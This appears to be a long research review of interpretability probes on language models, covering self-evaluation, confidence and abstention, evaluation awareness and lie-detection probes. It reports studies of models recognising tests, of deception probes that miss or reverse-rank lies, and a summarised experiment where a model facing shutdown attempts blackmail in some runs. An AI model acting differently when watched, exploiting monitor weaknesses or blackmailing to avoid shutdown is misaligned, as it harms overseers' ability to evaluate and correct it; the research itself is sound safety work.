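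The results in the first column support a second-order account. Among wrong answers, an answer's probability hardly predicted whether Gemma would flag it, so Gemma was not just rejecting answers it had found unlikely. The probe predicted the flags very well (0.892 in another analysis in the same paper, still far above the output signals). Gemma had already done much of the evaluation by the line break, before it read the instruction to check its answer.

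A high score in this column means that the probe predicts Gemma's verdict on an answer. It doesn't mean that the probe finds errors, because Gemma judges most of its wrong answers to be right. Across all answers, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. A monitor that used this probe to look for errors would miss most of the errors that Gemma misses. To avoid that, its designers would have to train it on whether answers are right, and then measure how many of those errors it catches.

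The probe detects some doubt even when Gemma says "yes" to its own answer. Gemma changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just endorsed, and the probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the output signals.

Gemma was also better at rejecting wrong answers it had not produced. On one set of questions, it endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. The prompt attributed both kinds to "the candidate", so the difference did not come from a label identifying Gemma's own answers. A more likely reason is that a model's own errors are the wrong answers it favored most to begin with.

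### Can it tell which errors it can correct?

The second column of the table is about correction. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, and none of its output signals predicted which new answers were right. The 0.475 comes from combining the answer's probability, the stated confidence and the strength of the verdict. Each of these scored slightly above 0.5 alone, so the lower combined score probably comes from the regression fitting noise rather than from a real reversed ranking. The best single output signal scored 0.531, which is a fairer comparison for the probe's 0.614.

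On this evidence, the probe weakly predicts whether a correction will work. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error, but their controls don't rule out a simpler explanation. A classifier given only word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer predicted correct second answers with an AUROC of 0.585. If that figure applies to the same 856 cases, most of the probe's advantage over chance could come from differences in the kind of question asked.

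The researchers also controlled for how often the model got each question right over 20 attempts. The probe still added information, but the baseline scored 0.915, which suggests that the analysis included many easy cases where the model kept a right answer. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about the harder problem of predicting which changes succeed.

Other results are stronger but hard to combine. On wrong answers that the model changed, the probe scored 0.679 in Qwen 2.5 7B, against 0.575 for the output signals. In Gemma, it scored 0.862 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the output signals were near chance. But a probe trained on trivia scored only 0.547 at predicting successful corrections on this task. If Gemma has an internal signal that it can correct an answer, the signal apparently does not lie along one direction that works for both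 tasks.

Interventions confirm that the state at the line break can affect error detection. When the answer was blanked out, Gemma could barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the line-break state at layer 30 recovered about 74% of this ability. But ablating the line-break state alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At layer 27, ablating both tokens reduced error detection much more than ablating the answer token alone.

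### Checking arithmetic before computing it

A model can also miss an error because it checks for one in too early a layer. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters could judge short worked solutions, such as one stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and concluding that Jane has 13 apples. The models often caught such errors, relying heavily on what the researchers call consistency heads, which are attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two stated results.

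These heads can only detect a mismatch between the equation's result and the final answer. When both contained the same error, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples," the models usually accepted the solution. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at detecting errors fell from about 60% to 12%. Yet all four models gave the right sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves.

The models could add, but they did not use the sum in the check. The components that computed the sum were mostly in higher layers, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B a probe could read the correct result only there. Attention at layer 12 reads what earlier tokens held after layer 11. If the sum first appears at layer 22, later tokens can use it only from layer 23 upwards, so a check at layer 12 cannot use it at any token.

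Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by taking Qwen's layer-22 activation at the first digit of the stated sum and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the solutions with two matching errors rose by around 81 percentage points, and performance on ordinary errors did not drop much. The other three models showed a similar trend. The check therefore appears to work once it has the right number to compare with.

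The study gives good evidence about why these models failed, but the task was adding two single-digit numbers. A larger or better-trained model could run a second check in its later layers. The study also used errors the researchers inserted, so it doesn't show how models evaluate their own mistakes.

A monitor can make the comparison that these small models skip. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit sums and read its activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. One detector used two probes, one to predict the first digit the model would write and the other to predict the first digit of the correct answer, and reported an error if they disagreed. On a set where half the model's answers were wrong, detectors of this general kind were near chance in the early layers, but most were over 90% accurate in the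 later ones.

A probe that predicts the correct answer might have learned to add the numbers itself. The evidence against this is that probes at layer 5 could read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly but still couldn't predict the sum. This doesn't settle the question, because the digits might be in a form that is harder for a probe to use that early. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that later layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct result and that the probe refines it.

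The detectors, trained on bare sums, were also about 85% accurate on steps in written solutions to word problems. One detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. Asking the model to redo each flagged step corrected at most 21 of the wrong ones (11.8%) and left the right ones unchanged under most wordings of the request.

### Does confidence change what a model does?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer a question or abstain, and not only how it rates itself. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, then saw them again with a fifth option for abstaining. Its first-round confidence, based on the probability of the option it chose, predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other features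 they measured. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

The causal evidence comes from steering Gemma 3 27B at the last token of the prompt, just before it chose an option. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The effect peaked at layer 31, halfway through the network.

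Whether the vector represents confidence alone is less clear. The researchers built it by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where that preference was weak, so it could also contain a preference for answering. A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the answers. But Gemma picks whichever option has the highest probability, so that shift is nearly the same thing as its decision to answer or abstain.

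The first-round results are better evidence that the relevant state is confidence, because the researchers measured confidence when the model had no option to abstain. Models' verbal confidence ratings also predicted abstention, even after accounting for their answer probabilities. The combined evidence is fairly convincing because confidence measured in one setting predicts the decision in another, and changing a closely related internal state changes that decision.

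Abstaining was not a very selective way to avoid errors, though. Between the two extremes of steering, the share of questions that Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that it got about half of the additional four-option questions right, so many of the answers it had withheld would have been correct.

Gemma also did not reliably use its confidence when asked to. The researchers told it to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, using an instruction that worked for GPT-4o. Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Its behaviour depended heavily on the wording. Of the 20 rewordings they tried, 13 made it abstain more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%.

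### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

The confidence signal in Gemma came from the model's normal training. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) studies ten open-weight models that received extra training to predict their own accuracy. Before each model answered a multiple-choice question, a probe attached after its last layer predicted how much probability the model would give to the right option. Without this training, the models' estimates in words barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After it, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on topics held out from training. Some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of a stated number.

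The trained predictions followed different signals on different questions. On questions close to the training data, they followed the model's accuracy. On more distant ones, they followed its output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one of the M options:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. If a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01. On questions like this, the trained models tended to predict an accuracy that was far too high.

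The same model could switch between signals. Models trained on arithmetic followed their accuracy on a new category of arithmetic, but their consistency on science and medicine. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how well it performs on familiar topics, much as an outside observer would, and on other topics relies on how consistent its answers are.

Consistency is the kind of signal a first-order account describes, so this training did not teach models to recognise their confident errors on unfamiliar topics. That is compatible with the second-order evidence from Gemma, because these models made their predictions before answering, when they had no finished answer to evaluate. It also suggests that a probe trained to detect errors may measure only decisiveness on new subjects, even if it appears to measure accuracy on its test set.

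Moving the probe to the middle of the network preserved its ability to track consistency but largely removed its ability to track accuracy. The consistency signal is therefore present before the final layers turn it into answer probabilities. Accuracy tracking may have dropped because information about accuracy sits deeper in the network, or because a probe in the middle can train only the layers below it, which left the model less capacity to learn its own accuracy. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

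### Why the token matters as much as the layer

The table brings together the positions where interventions had the largest effects in Gemma 3 27B.

| What Gemma had to do | Token | Most effective layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| State its confidence | Line break after the answer | 21–25 (steering) | 34–40% |
| State its confidence | Final colon of the prompt | 30–35 (steering) | 48–56% |
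| Judge its answer | Last token of the answer | 15 (patching) | 24% |
| Judge its answer | Line break after the answer | 30 (patching) | 48% |
| Judge its answer | Last token of the prompt | 35 (patching) | 56% |
| Answer or abstain | Last token of the prompt | 31 (steering) | 50% |

Within the single task of judging an answer, the best layer ranges from 15 to 35 depending on the token. The information moves to higher layers at later tokens. At the token just after the line break, a probe can still predict Gemma's verdict, but restoring the activation there at any layer did not restore error detection.

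The token just before the answer is the clearest evidence that position matters. Steering, patching and ablation there had no effect on the confidence rating that Gemma later gave, even though the token's final state produces the first word of the answer and, on a first-order account, should affect confidence too. A probe there also explained much less of the variation in ratings than one at the line break. In the abstention task, by contrast, Gemma has to decide before it writes anything, and steering at the last token before its response had a large effect on the decision.

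A monitor meant to predict whether the model will attempt an answer should thus read before the answer begins, but it can read the model's evaluation of what it wrote only after the answer is complete. In Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers, information about confidence builds up during the reasoning and peaks at its last token, where a probe can read it about as well as at the line break after the final answer.

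## How early does a model register that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass its safety evaluations and still cause harm in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

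Probes can sometimes tell test prompts from ordinary ones after a single layer. At that depth, though, a probe may only be detecting the prompt's wording. The clearest evidence that a model acts on recognizing a test comes from an experiment that covered more than half of the network's layers, so it doesn't identify a precise depth.

### Six states in five models

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, looked for six "functional metacognitive states", internal variables that they expected to influence how a model reasons. For each state, they made 200 pairs of prompts, with each pair framing the same question in two different ways. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the two framings using the activation at the prompt's last token.

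| State | One framing | The other framing | Qwen3-14B, best layer | Qwen3-30B, layer 0 | Qwen3-30B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will be scored | A friend is asking casually | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| Self-assessed capability | You are a maths expert | You are a small model that often errs | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Perceived risk | This is safety-critical | This is only practice | 88% | 95% | 100% |
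| Computational effort | Answer immediately | Take your time | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Audience expertise | Explain to a PhD researcher | Explain to a 5-year-old | 83% | 64% | 99% |
| Intentionality | Give only a precise answer | Explore the topic creatively | 85% | 81% | 100% |

In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, probe accuracy for most states peaked at layers 4 to 6 (10% to 15% depth), while accuracy for audience expertise peaked at layer 18 (45% depth). In Qwen3-30B, which has 48 layers, the probe for computational effort was already 100% accurate at layer 0, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues number layers from zero, so layer 0 is the output of the first layer. Accuracy peaked at layer 22 (46% depth) for intentionality and layer 31 (65% depth) for audience expertise.

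The early peaks in Qwen3-14B are not very distinct. Probe accuracy for evaluation awareness was 86% at layer 6 and 80% at the last layer. A fifth of the 400 prompts were held out for testing, so the difference is about five prompts. The study also covers a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama 4 Scout, but nearly all the probe accuracies for these two are multiples of one seventh. This suggests that each test set had only seven prompts, too few to show how accuracy changes with depth.

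### What a probe can read after one layer

Both prompts in a pair end with the same question, so the last token starts with the same vector in each. Any difference that a probe finds there after the first layer must have arrived through that layer's attention, which adds a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens so far:

update = a₁v(w₁) + a₂v(w₂) + … + aₙv(wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the token at position i, v(wᵢ) is what attention reads from it, and aᵢ is its weight. No earlier layer has combined the words, so each v(wᵢ) depends only on the token itself. The layer's MLP can then transform this mixture, but the mixture contains little information about how the words fit together.

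That can be enough to separate the framings perfectly. Suppose a probe's direction gives "immediately" a score of +1, "time" a score of −1 and most other words a score near zero. If attention gives each of these two words a weight of 0.02, the probe's output is +0.02 for one framing and −0.02 for the other. The difference is tiny, but it has the same sign in every pair because the framing sentences never change. The probe classifies every prompt correctly as long as the words of the question shift its output by less than 0.02.

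A perfect score at layer 0 therefore shows only that information about the framing has reached the last token, not that the model has decided how much effort to make or concluded that it is being tested. Singh and colleagues found a similar confound when simple classifiers succeeded using only the vectors of words in the prompt.

The late rise of audience expertise and intentionality may also have a simple cause, the format of the questions in their prompts. These are the only two states whose prompts used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The other four used school maths problems from GSM8K. A long list of options between the framing and the last token could dilute the framing's contribution to the sum above, so the model might need more layers to recover it. Li and colleagues instead interpret the late rise as a hierarchy, in which the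 model encodes simple states early and computes more complex ones gradually. Using the same questions for all six states would test whether the question format explains the delay.

The study found that the six probe directions are nearly at right angles. This does not rule out a wording effect either, because six different sets of words would also produce six different directions.

### Separating the wording from the situation

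A useful control would include words associated with testing in a prompt that doesn't imply the model is being tested. For example, the prompt might say that a friend's homework will be scored for correctness, then ask the question casually. If a probe classifies this prompt as a test, that suggests it is responding to the word "scored" rather than tracking the model's situation.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a control of this kind to study beliefs. They measured how much more easily they could decode "Paris" than "New York" from a model's activations while it worked out the capital of France. Across many such questions, the median difference in Gemma 3 27B was 0.45 with no misleading text. It fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer, as in "New York is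 a city", and to −0.35 when the prompt asserted that the wrong answer was correct. The mention alone accounted for about 14% of the total shift in Gemma 3 27B and about 30% in Llama 3 70B.

For the opposite control, researchers could keep the situation the same and change the words. They could train the probe on prompts that say the answer will be scored, then test it on prompts that describe an exam in entirely different words. A classifier given only word counts would provide a baseline. If the model assesses its situation in later layers, accuracy on these controls should be poor at layer 0 and rise with depth. The layer where it rises would be a much better estimate of when the model registers a test.

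There is some evidence that a test signal can survive rewording. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, trained a probe on prompts typical of either testing or deployment, then applied it to reworded versions of held-out prompts. Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy at distinguishing test prompts from deployment prompts fell from 57.5% to 33.8% after the rewording, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. The probe evidently did not depend on exact phrasing, but it could still have relied on subject matter, which a paraphrase preserves.

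### Transfer and steering in the six-state study

One reply Li and colleagues give to the worry that their probes learned shortcuts is that the probes also work on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions unlike the maths and multiple-choice questions used to train them. Average accuracy on SimpleQA was 94% in Qwen3-14B and 80% in Qwen3-30B.

This is good evidence that the probes did not just learn features of the training questions. But the new prompts used the same framing sentences, so a probe that detects words like "scored" or "immediately" could transfer too.

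The failures also fit a wording effect in the early layers. In Qwen3-30B, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for computational effort and to 50%, no better than guessing, for perceived risk. Audience expertise and intentionality, whose best probes were much deeper, both reached 100%. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to probes in the first two layers and accept that early layers may encode surface features of the task. In the example above, replacing maths problems with trivia would change the other words in the sum, which could easily move a reading of 0.02 across the probe's threshold.

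Their second reply is that steering along the probe directions changes behaviour. Steering Qwen3-30B towards low effort shortened its answers by 28%. Its accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, but that is only one more right answer out of 16. Steering Qwen3-14B towards high capability raised its accuracy from 25% to 44%, or from four right answers to seven. With the same steering, Qwen3-30B got one fewer answer right.

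The shorter answers suggest that the effort direction has some influence. But a direction that represents the instruction "answer immediately" should also shorten answers, so we can't tell from this result whether the direction represents an instruction or a state of the model.

The steering results for evaluation awareness are even less supportive. In Qwen3-30B, telling the model that its answer would be scored made its writing more formal, by 0.64 on the study's scale. Steering towards the same state made its writing less formal, by 0.18, and doubled its use of contractions. Li and colleagues suggest that the probe direction and the behavioural measure have opposite signs. This doesn't explain why the prompt and the steering vector, which are supposed to produce the same state, moved the same measure in opposite directions.

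### A state that probes can read but steering does not change

Audience expertise was decodable at 99% in Qwen3-30B, but steering along its direction changed the study's measure of technical language by only −0.04. The effect was also close to zero in Qwen3-14B. Li and colleagues conclude that the model encodes this state without using it when it writes.

That conclusion is too strong. Prompting Qwen3-30B to write for a researcher instead of a child raised the same measure by 1.82, so the model clearly uses information about its audience. Adding this particular vector at this layer and strength had no effect, but the probe may have found a direction that separates the prompts and that later layers do not use. The model could also get the audience directly from the instruction, through attention, as it writes.

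The vector may also have been too small. Li and colleagues added a vector of length 1, but activations in large models are usually much longer. Heidari and colleagues scaled their steering vectors to the average length of the activations. In the 235-billion-parameter model, steering did change the audience measure, but by −0.50, the opposite of the intended effect. Steering all six states together changed it by +0.85. Steering with this vector can therefore have an effect, and an obvious next test would be to use a larger one.

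### Removing the idea of a test

The blackmail experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* keeps the prompt the same and changes only the activations, which avoids the problem of wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens as the model read the prompt, well before it began to reply.

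Gurnee and colleagues listed 28 words and word fragments that clearly expressed the idea of an artificial scenario, including "simulation" and "benchmark". They removed the corresponding directions at every token position throughout the workspace band, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model says the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
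| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The result in the first row is partly expected, since J-lens directions are chosen for their effect on what the model says. The second row is more informative because none of the removed words is about blackmail. If the ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated group only about 1 time in 10,000.

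This is much stronger evidence than a probe that separates two framings, because it shows that removing a specific set of concepts changes a consequential decision. The remaining alternative explanation is that removing 28 directions disrupted the model more generally, which researchers could check by removing 28 unrelated ones.

Recognizing the test was also only one reason the model did not attempt blackmail. In 93% of the ablated runs it still made no attempt, typically because it judged blackmail to be wrong whatever its situation. The ablation covered layers from 38% to 92% depth, so it shows that the model uses these concepts somewhere in that range, but it does not show where the model first forms them.

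### Do probes on real prompts agree on a depth?

Several studies have compared benchmark questions with messages that people sent to chatbots. Heidari and colleagues built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts in which the model was told it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They tested whether this direction separated real conversations from prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In all six open models, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

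The depth at which AUROC peaked varied by model. In Nemotron-49B, AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then fell to around chance. The paper places the peaks of the other five models at "early-to-middle depth" in one passage and "middle-to-end depth" in another, so their exact depth is unclear.

The choice of token also changed the result. When Heidari and colleagues averaged Nemotron's scores over all prompt tokens, the middle layers did separate the two groups, but in reverse (AUROC of about 0.3), with real conversations scoring as more test-like than the benchmark. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which studies a version of Qwen3.5-27B, allows for this kind of variation by choosing the best layer separately for each token position.

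Nayan and colleagues also averaged over tokens and found that, across 35 open models, the best layer was a median of 46% of the way through the network. Their test used questions designed to resemble testing or deployment, so the comparison is less natural.

Real prompts have their own confound, because benchmark questions have a recognisable format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from real user requests of similar length. When a language model rewrote the user requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probes classified over 94% of them as tests, but they classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests.

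Devbunova then trained new probes on both kinds of prompt in both formats, and these misclassified only 5% to 7% of the rewritten requests. The new probes may have learned to recognise tests, or they may have learned the style of the single dataset that supplied all the conversational test prompts. For each kind of probe, results were almost the same at all five reported layers, from 8 to 31 of the model's 32.

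| Study | Model | Tokens read | Where probes could detect a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Last | Best at layer 6 (15%) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Last | 99% accurate from layer 0 |
| Heidari and colleagues | Nemotron-49B | Last | Earliest layers only |
| Nayan and colleagues | 35 open models | Average of all | Best at a median depth of 46% |
| Devbunova | Llama 3.1 8B | Last | About equally well from layer 8 to 31 |

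These studies disagree on the depth. Most find a readable signal by the middle of the network, as one would expect if many tests are recognisable from cues in the text.

Different measures of evaluation awareness may also be measuring different things. Nayan and colleagues compared six such measures across models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. Heidari and colleagues found that a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested, with rank correlations below 0.19 at every layer.

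Results from interventions also conflict. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at layers 4, 9 and 15 simultaneously (13% to 47% depth). Steering towards "evaluation" made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, while random vectors had no such effect. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, removing the idea of a test made behaviour worse. The two interventions probably targeted different states.

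Researchers could narrow down the depth by repeating the blackmail experiment with the ablation starting at progressively later layers and always ending at 92% depth. If ablation increased blackmail when it started at 50% but not when it started at 60%, the model probably used the test-related concepts between those depths. Because the model attempted blackmail in only 7% of ablated runs, each starting point would need many more than 180 runs.

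## Which depth best reveals deception to a probe?

No single depth works best. In the most direct comparison so far, reading a deeper layer improved a probe's detection of one kind of lie but reversed its ranking on another. Training examples usually matter more than the layer, partly because many probes seem to detect features that accompany lies rather than the lying itself.

The sentence "I don't know whether you are a man or a woman" would be true from most models, but it is a lie from models that researchers have trained to believe the user is a woman and to deny knowing it. A probe can detect this lie only by reading a self-monitoring signal. Other lies are easier to detect without one. For example, a probe could flag "Paris is in Italy" by recognising that it is false, or by detecting an instruction to deceive in the prompt.

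It is also hard to say which examples count as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper contrasts this with a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, but may have no idea what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a similar reflex. A model playing a deceptive character may just be following instructions. Some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts its earlier one may be honest.

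Many probe studies therefore test for lying, defined as stating something the model believes to be false. This definition avoids questions about intent, but researchers still need evidence of what the model believes.

### From false sentences to lies

Azaria and Mitchell built an influential early probe in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network that used the activations of OPT-6.7B or Llama 2 7B to judge whether a statement was true. Both models have 32 layers, and the researchers tested layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32, leaving out the first half of the network. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth to check that it had not just learned about particular subjects. Because the models were reading these statements rather than asserting them, the probe measured whether a text was true, not whether a model was lying.

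Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to lying. They trained linear probes to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to be dishonest, then tested them where a model deceived without being told to. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false positives. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in the released code that set the alarm threshold. Correcting it reduced the 96% figure to 73.2%.

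### A peak at two-thirds depth

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, measured how deception detection changes with depth. They asked six models to argue for either a right or a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition, marketing and business ethics. Four were Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two were DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion. At each layer, a logistic-regression probe used the activation at the final token to predict whether the argument was deceptive.

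Probe accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, and then declined slightly. The peak was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in the ordinary 7B and 14B models, and about 90% in DeepSeek 7B.

This curve makes sense if the model first has to work out which answer is right, because larger models know more of the answers and the middle layers are often the best place to read what a text means. But this explanation also fits a probe that only detects that an argument supports a wrong answer, in which case a model reading another model's argument might produce the same signal. Boxo and colleagues also doubt that their examples capture true deception, because the models were following explicit prompts to argue for wrong answers.

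They also tested how many directions in the activations carry the information. They trained a probe, removed the direction it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. That took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B. Some of these directions may represent features that only happen to accompany arguments for wrong answers, such as strained wording. A probe that relies on them could do well on this dataset but fail on another.

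### Two depths and four kinds of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether the deeper layer is also better for detecting other lies. They probed Mistral Small 3.1 24B at 20% depth, the default in the earlier benchmark Liars' Bench, and at 66%, near Boxo and colleagues' peak. The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a set of conversations where an assistant lies or tells the truth. For this comparison they used only its fabrications, leaving out lies by omission and exaggeration.

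The four test sets came from Liars' Bench. In Convincing Game, the model follows an instruction to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In Gender Secret, a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender but denies it. The two Harm-Pressure sets involve hazardous subjects such as bioweapons. In the Choice set, the model picks a multiple-choice answer that contradicts a belief it showed elsewhere. In the Knowledge Report set, it denies knowing the answer to a question it had previously answered correctly.

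The table gives AUROCs at 20% depth and then at 66%.

| Probe | Convincing Game | Harm-Pressure Choice | Gender Secret | Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.64 → 0.31 | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Polynomial (adds interactions between features) | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.47 → 0.38 | 0.16 → 0.12 |
| Truth2D (separates truth from negation) | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.61 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
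| Mass-mean (difference between class averages) | 0.62 → 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.31 | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.14 → 0.19 |
| Repeated removal of directions | 0.74 → 0.82 | 0.64 → 0.31 | 0.41 → 0.55 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Follow-up question | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.29 | 0.42 → 0.12 |
| Upper bound | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 0.95 |

The logistic probe did better at the deeper layer on Convincing Game but much worse on Harm-Pressure Choice. On Gender Secret, its score rose from below chance at the shallower layer to slightly above chance at the deeper one, so neither layer was much use. On Knowledge Report, depth made almost no difference, and the probe ranked most cases the wrong way round at both layers. The more complex probes did not consistently do better.

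The logistic probe scored 0.76 on Convincing Game at 20% depth, which counts against a general rule that probes on early layers perform near chance. But two depths are too few to locate a peak, and Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The reversal on Harm-Pressure Choice may also be specific to this model or training set. In Gemma 2 27B, a logistic probe at about 67% depth, trained on all three kinds of DolusChat lie, scored 0.48 on Harm-Pressure Choice.

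### What does a score below chance mean?

An AUROC of 0.14 means that a lie outscores an honest answer in only 14% of pairs, so the probe separates the two groups fairly well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing every score would give an AUROC of 0.86. But reversing the scores would be unsafe without labelled examples of the new lies, because it would lower the AUROC on Convincing Game from 0.76 to 0.24.

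Reversing the deeper layer's score of 0.31 on Harm-Pressure Choice gives 0.69, a slightly better separation than the 0.64 at the earlier layer, so on this reading the deeper layer still carries the information. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may wash out surface features that the probe relies on. Losing those features should move the score towards 0.5, but it fell well below that.

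An invented example shows how a useful probe can produce a reversed ranking. Suppose the activations contain one feature for falsehood and another for specific detail, and training on fabrications produces this score:

score = falsehood + 3 × detail

A detailed fabricated answer has falsehood 1 and detail 1, so it scores 4, while a plain honest answer has 0 on both and scores 0. In the Knowledge Report set, a false "I don't know how to do that" has falsehood 1 and detail 0, so it scores 1. An honest answer that describes the method has falsehood 0 and detail 1, so it scores 3, a higher deception score than the lie.

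The falsehood feature worked correctly throughout this example, and a new probe trained on Knowledge Report could find that feature. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. Their scores fit this conclusion, but a misleading accompanying feature could produce the same scores.

The upper-bound probe, trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, scored about 0.95 on Knowledge Report at both depths, compared with about 0.14 for the ordinary logistic probe. This suggests that usable information is present but that the direction learned from other lies does not transfer.

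The comparison is imperfect because the upper-bound probe and the ordinary probe read different tokens. The ordinary probe read an average over the model's original response. For the upper-bound probe, the researchers added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in, and the probe read the last token. The added question could have made the model process information that was not readable before.

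The follow-up probe is a better comparison because it is not trained on the test set but reads the same tokens as the upper-bound probe, so the choice of tokens can't explain the gaps between their scores. At 66% depth, the follow-up probe scored 0.12 on Knowledge Report and 0.55 on Convincing Game, while the upper-bound probe scored 0.95 and 1.00.

Even a perfect upper bound does not show that the model registers its own lying, because a probe trained and tested within one set can use any difference between the two classes, including topic or wording. The labels are also uncertain. Cooney and colleagues report mislabelled cases in the Harm-Pressure setting, and Smith and colleagues warn that a model that denies hazardous knowledge might be refusing by reflex.

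### Lying or disobeying?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identify one accompanying feature that may explain some reversals. Post-training teaches models to be honest and also to follow instructions, so in many training sets a false answer also breaks a rule. A probe could learn to detect disobedience instead of lying.

To separate truthfulness from instruction-following, researchers asked a model a question such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. Each probe then scored two replies: "(13)", which is correct but uses the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. Of the ten probes tested in Llama 3.3 70B, nine came from earlier work. Eight of those nine scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly ranked the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. The ninth scored 0.96 but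 gave reversed results on other tests.

The probe trained on DolusChat scored 0.03, the lowest. That score may help explain Moustafa and colleagues' results, because denying hazardous knowledge is close to what safety training teaches a model to do. A probe that treats obedience as honesty would score such a denial as honest. This is an inference from a different model and a much simpler kind of obedience, and someone would need to test it directly in Mistral.

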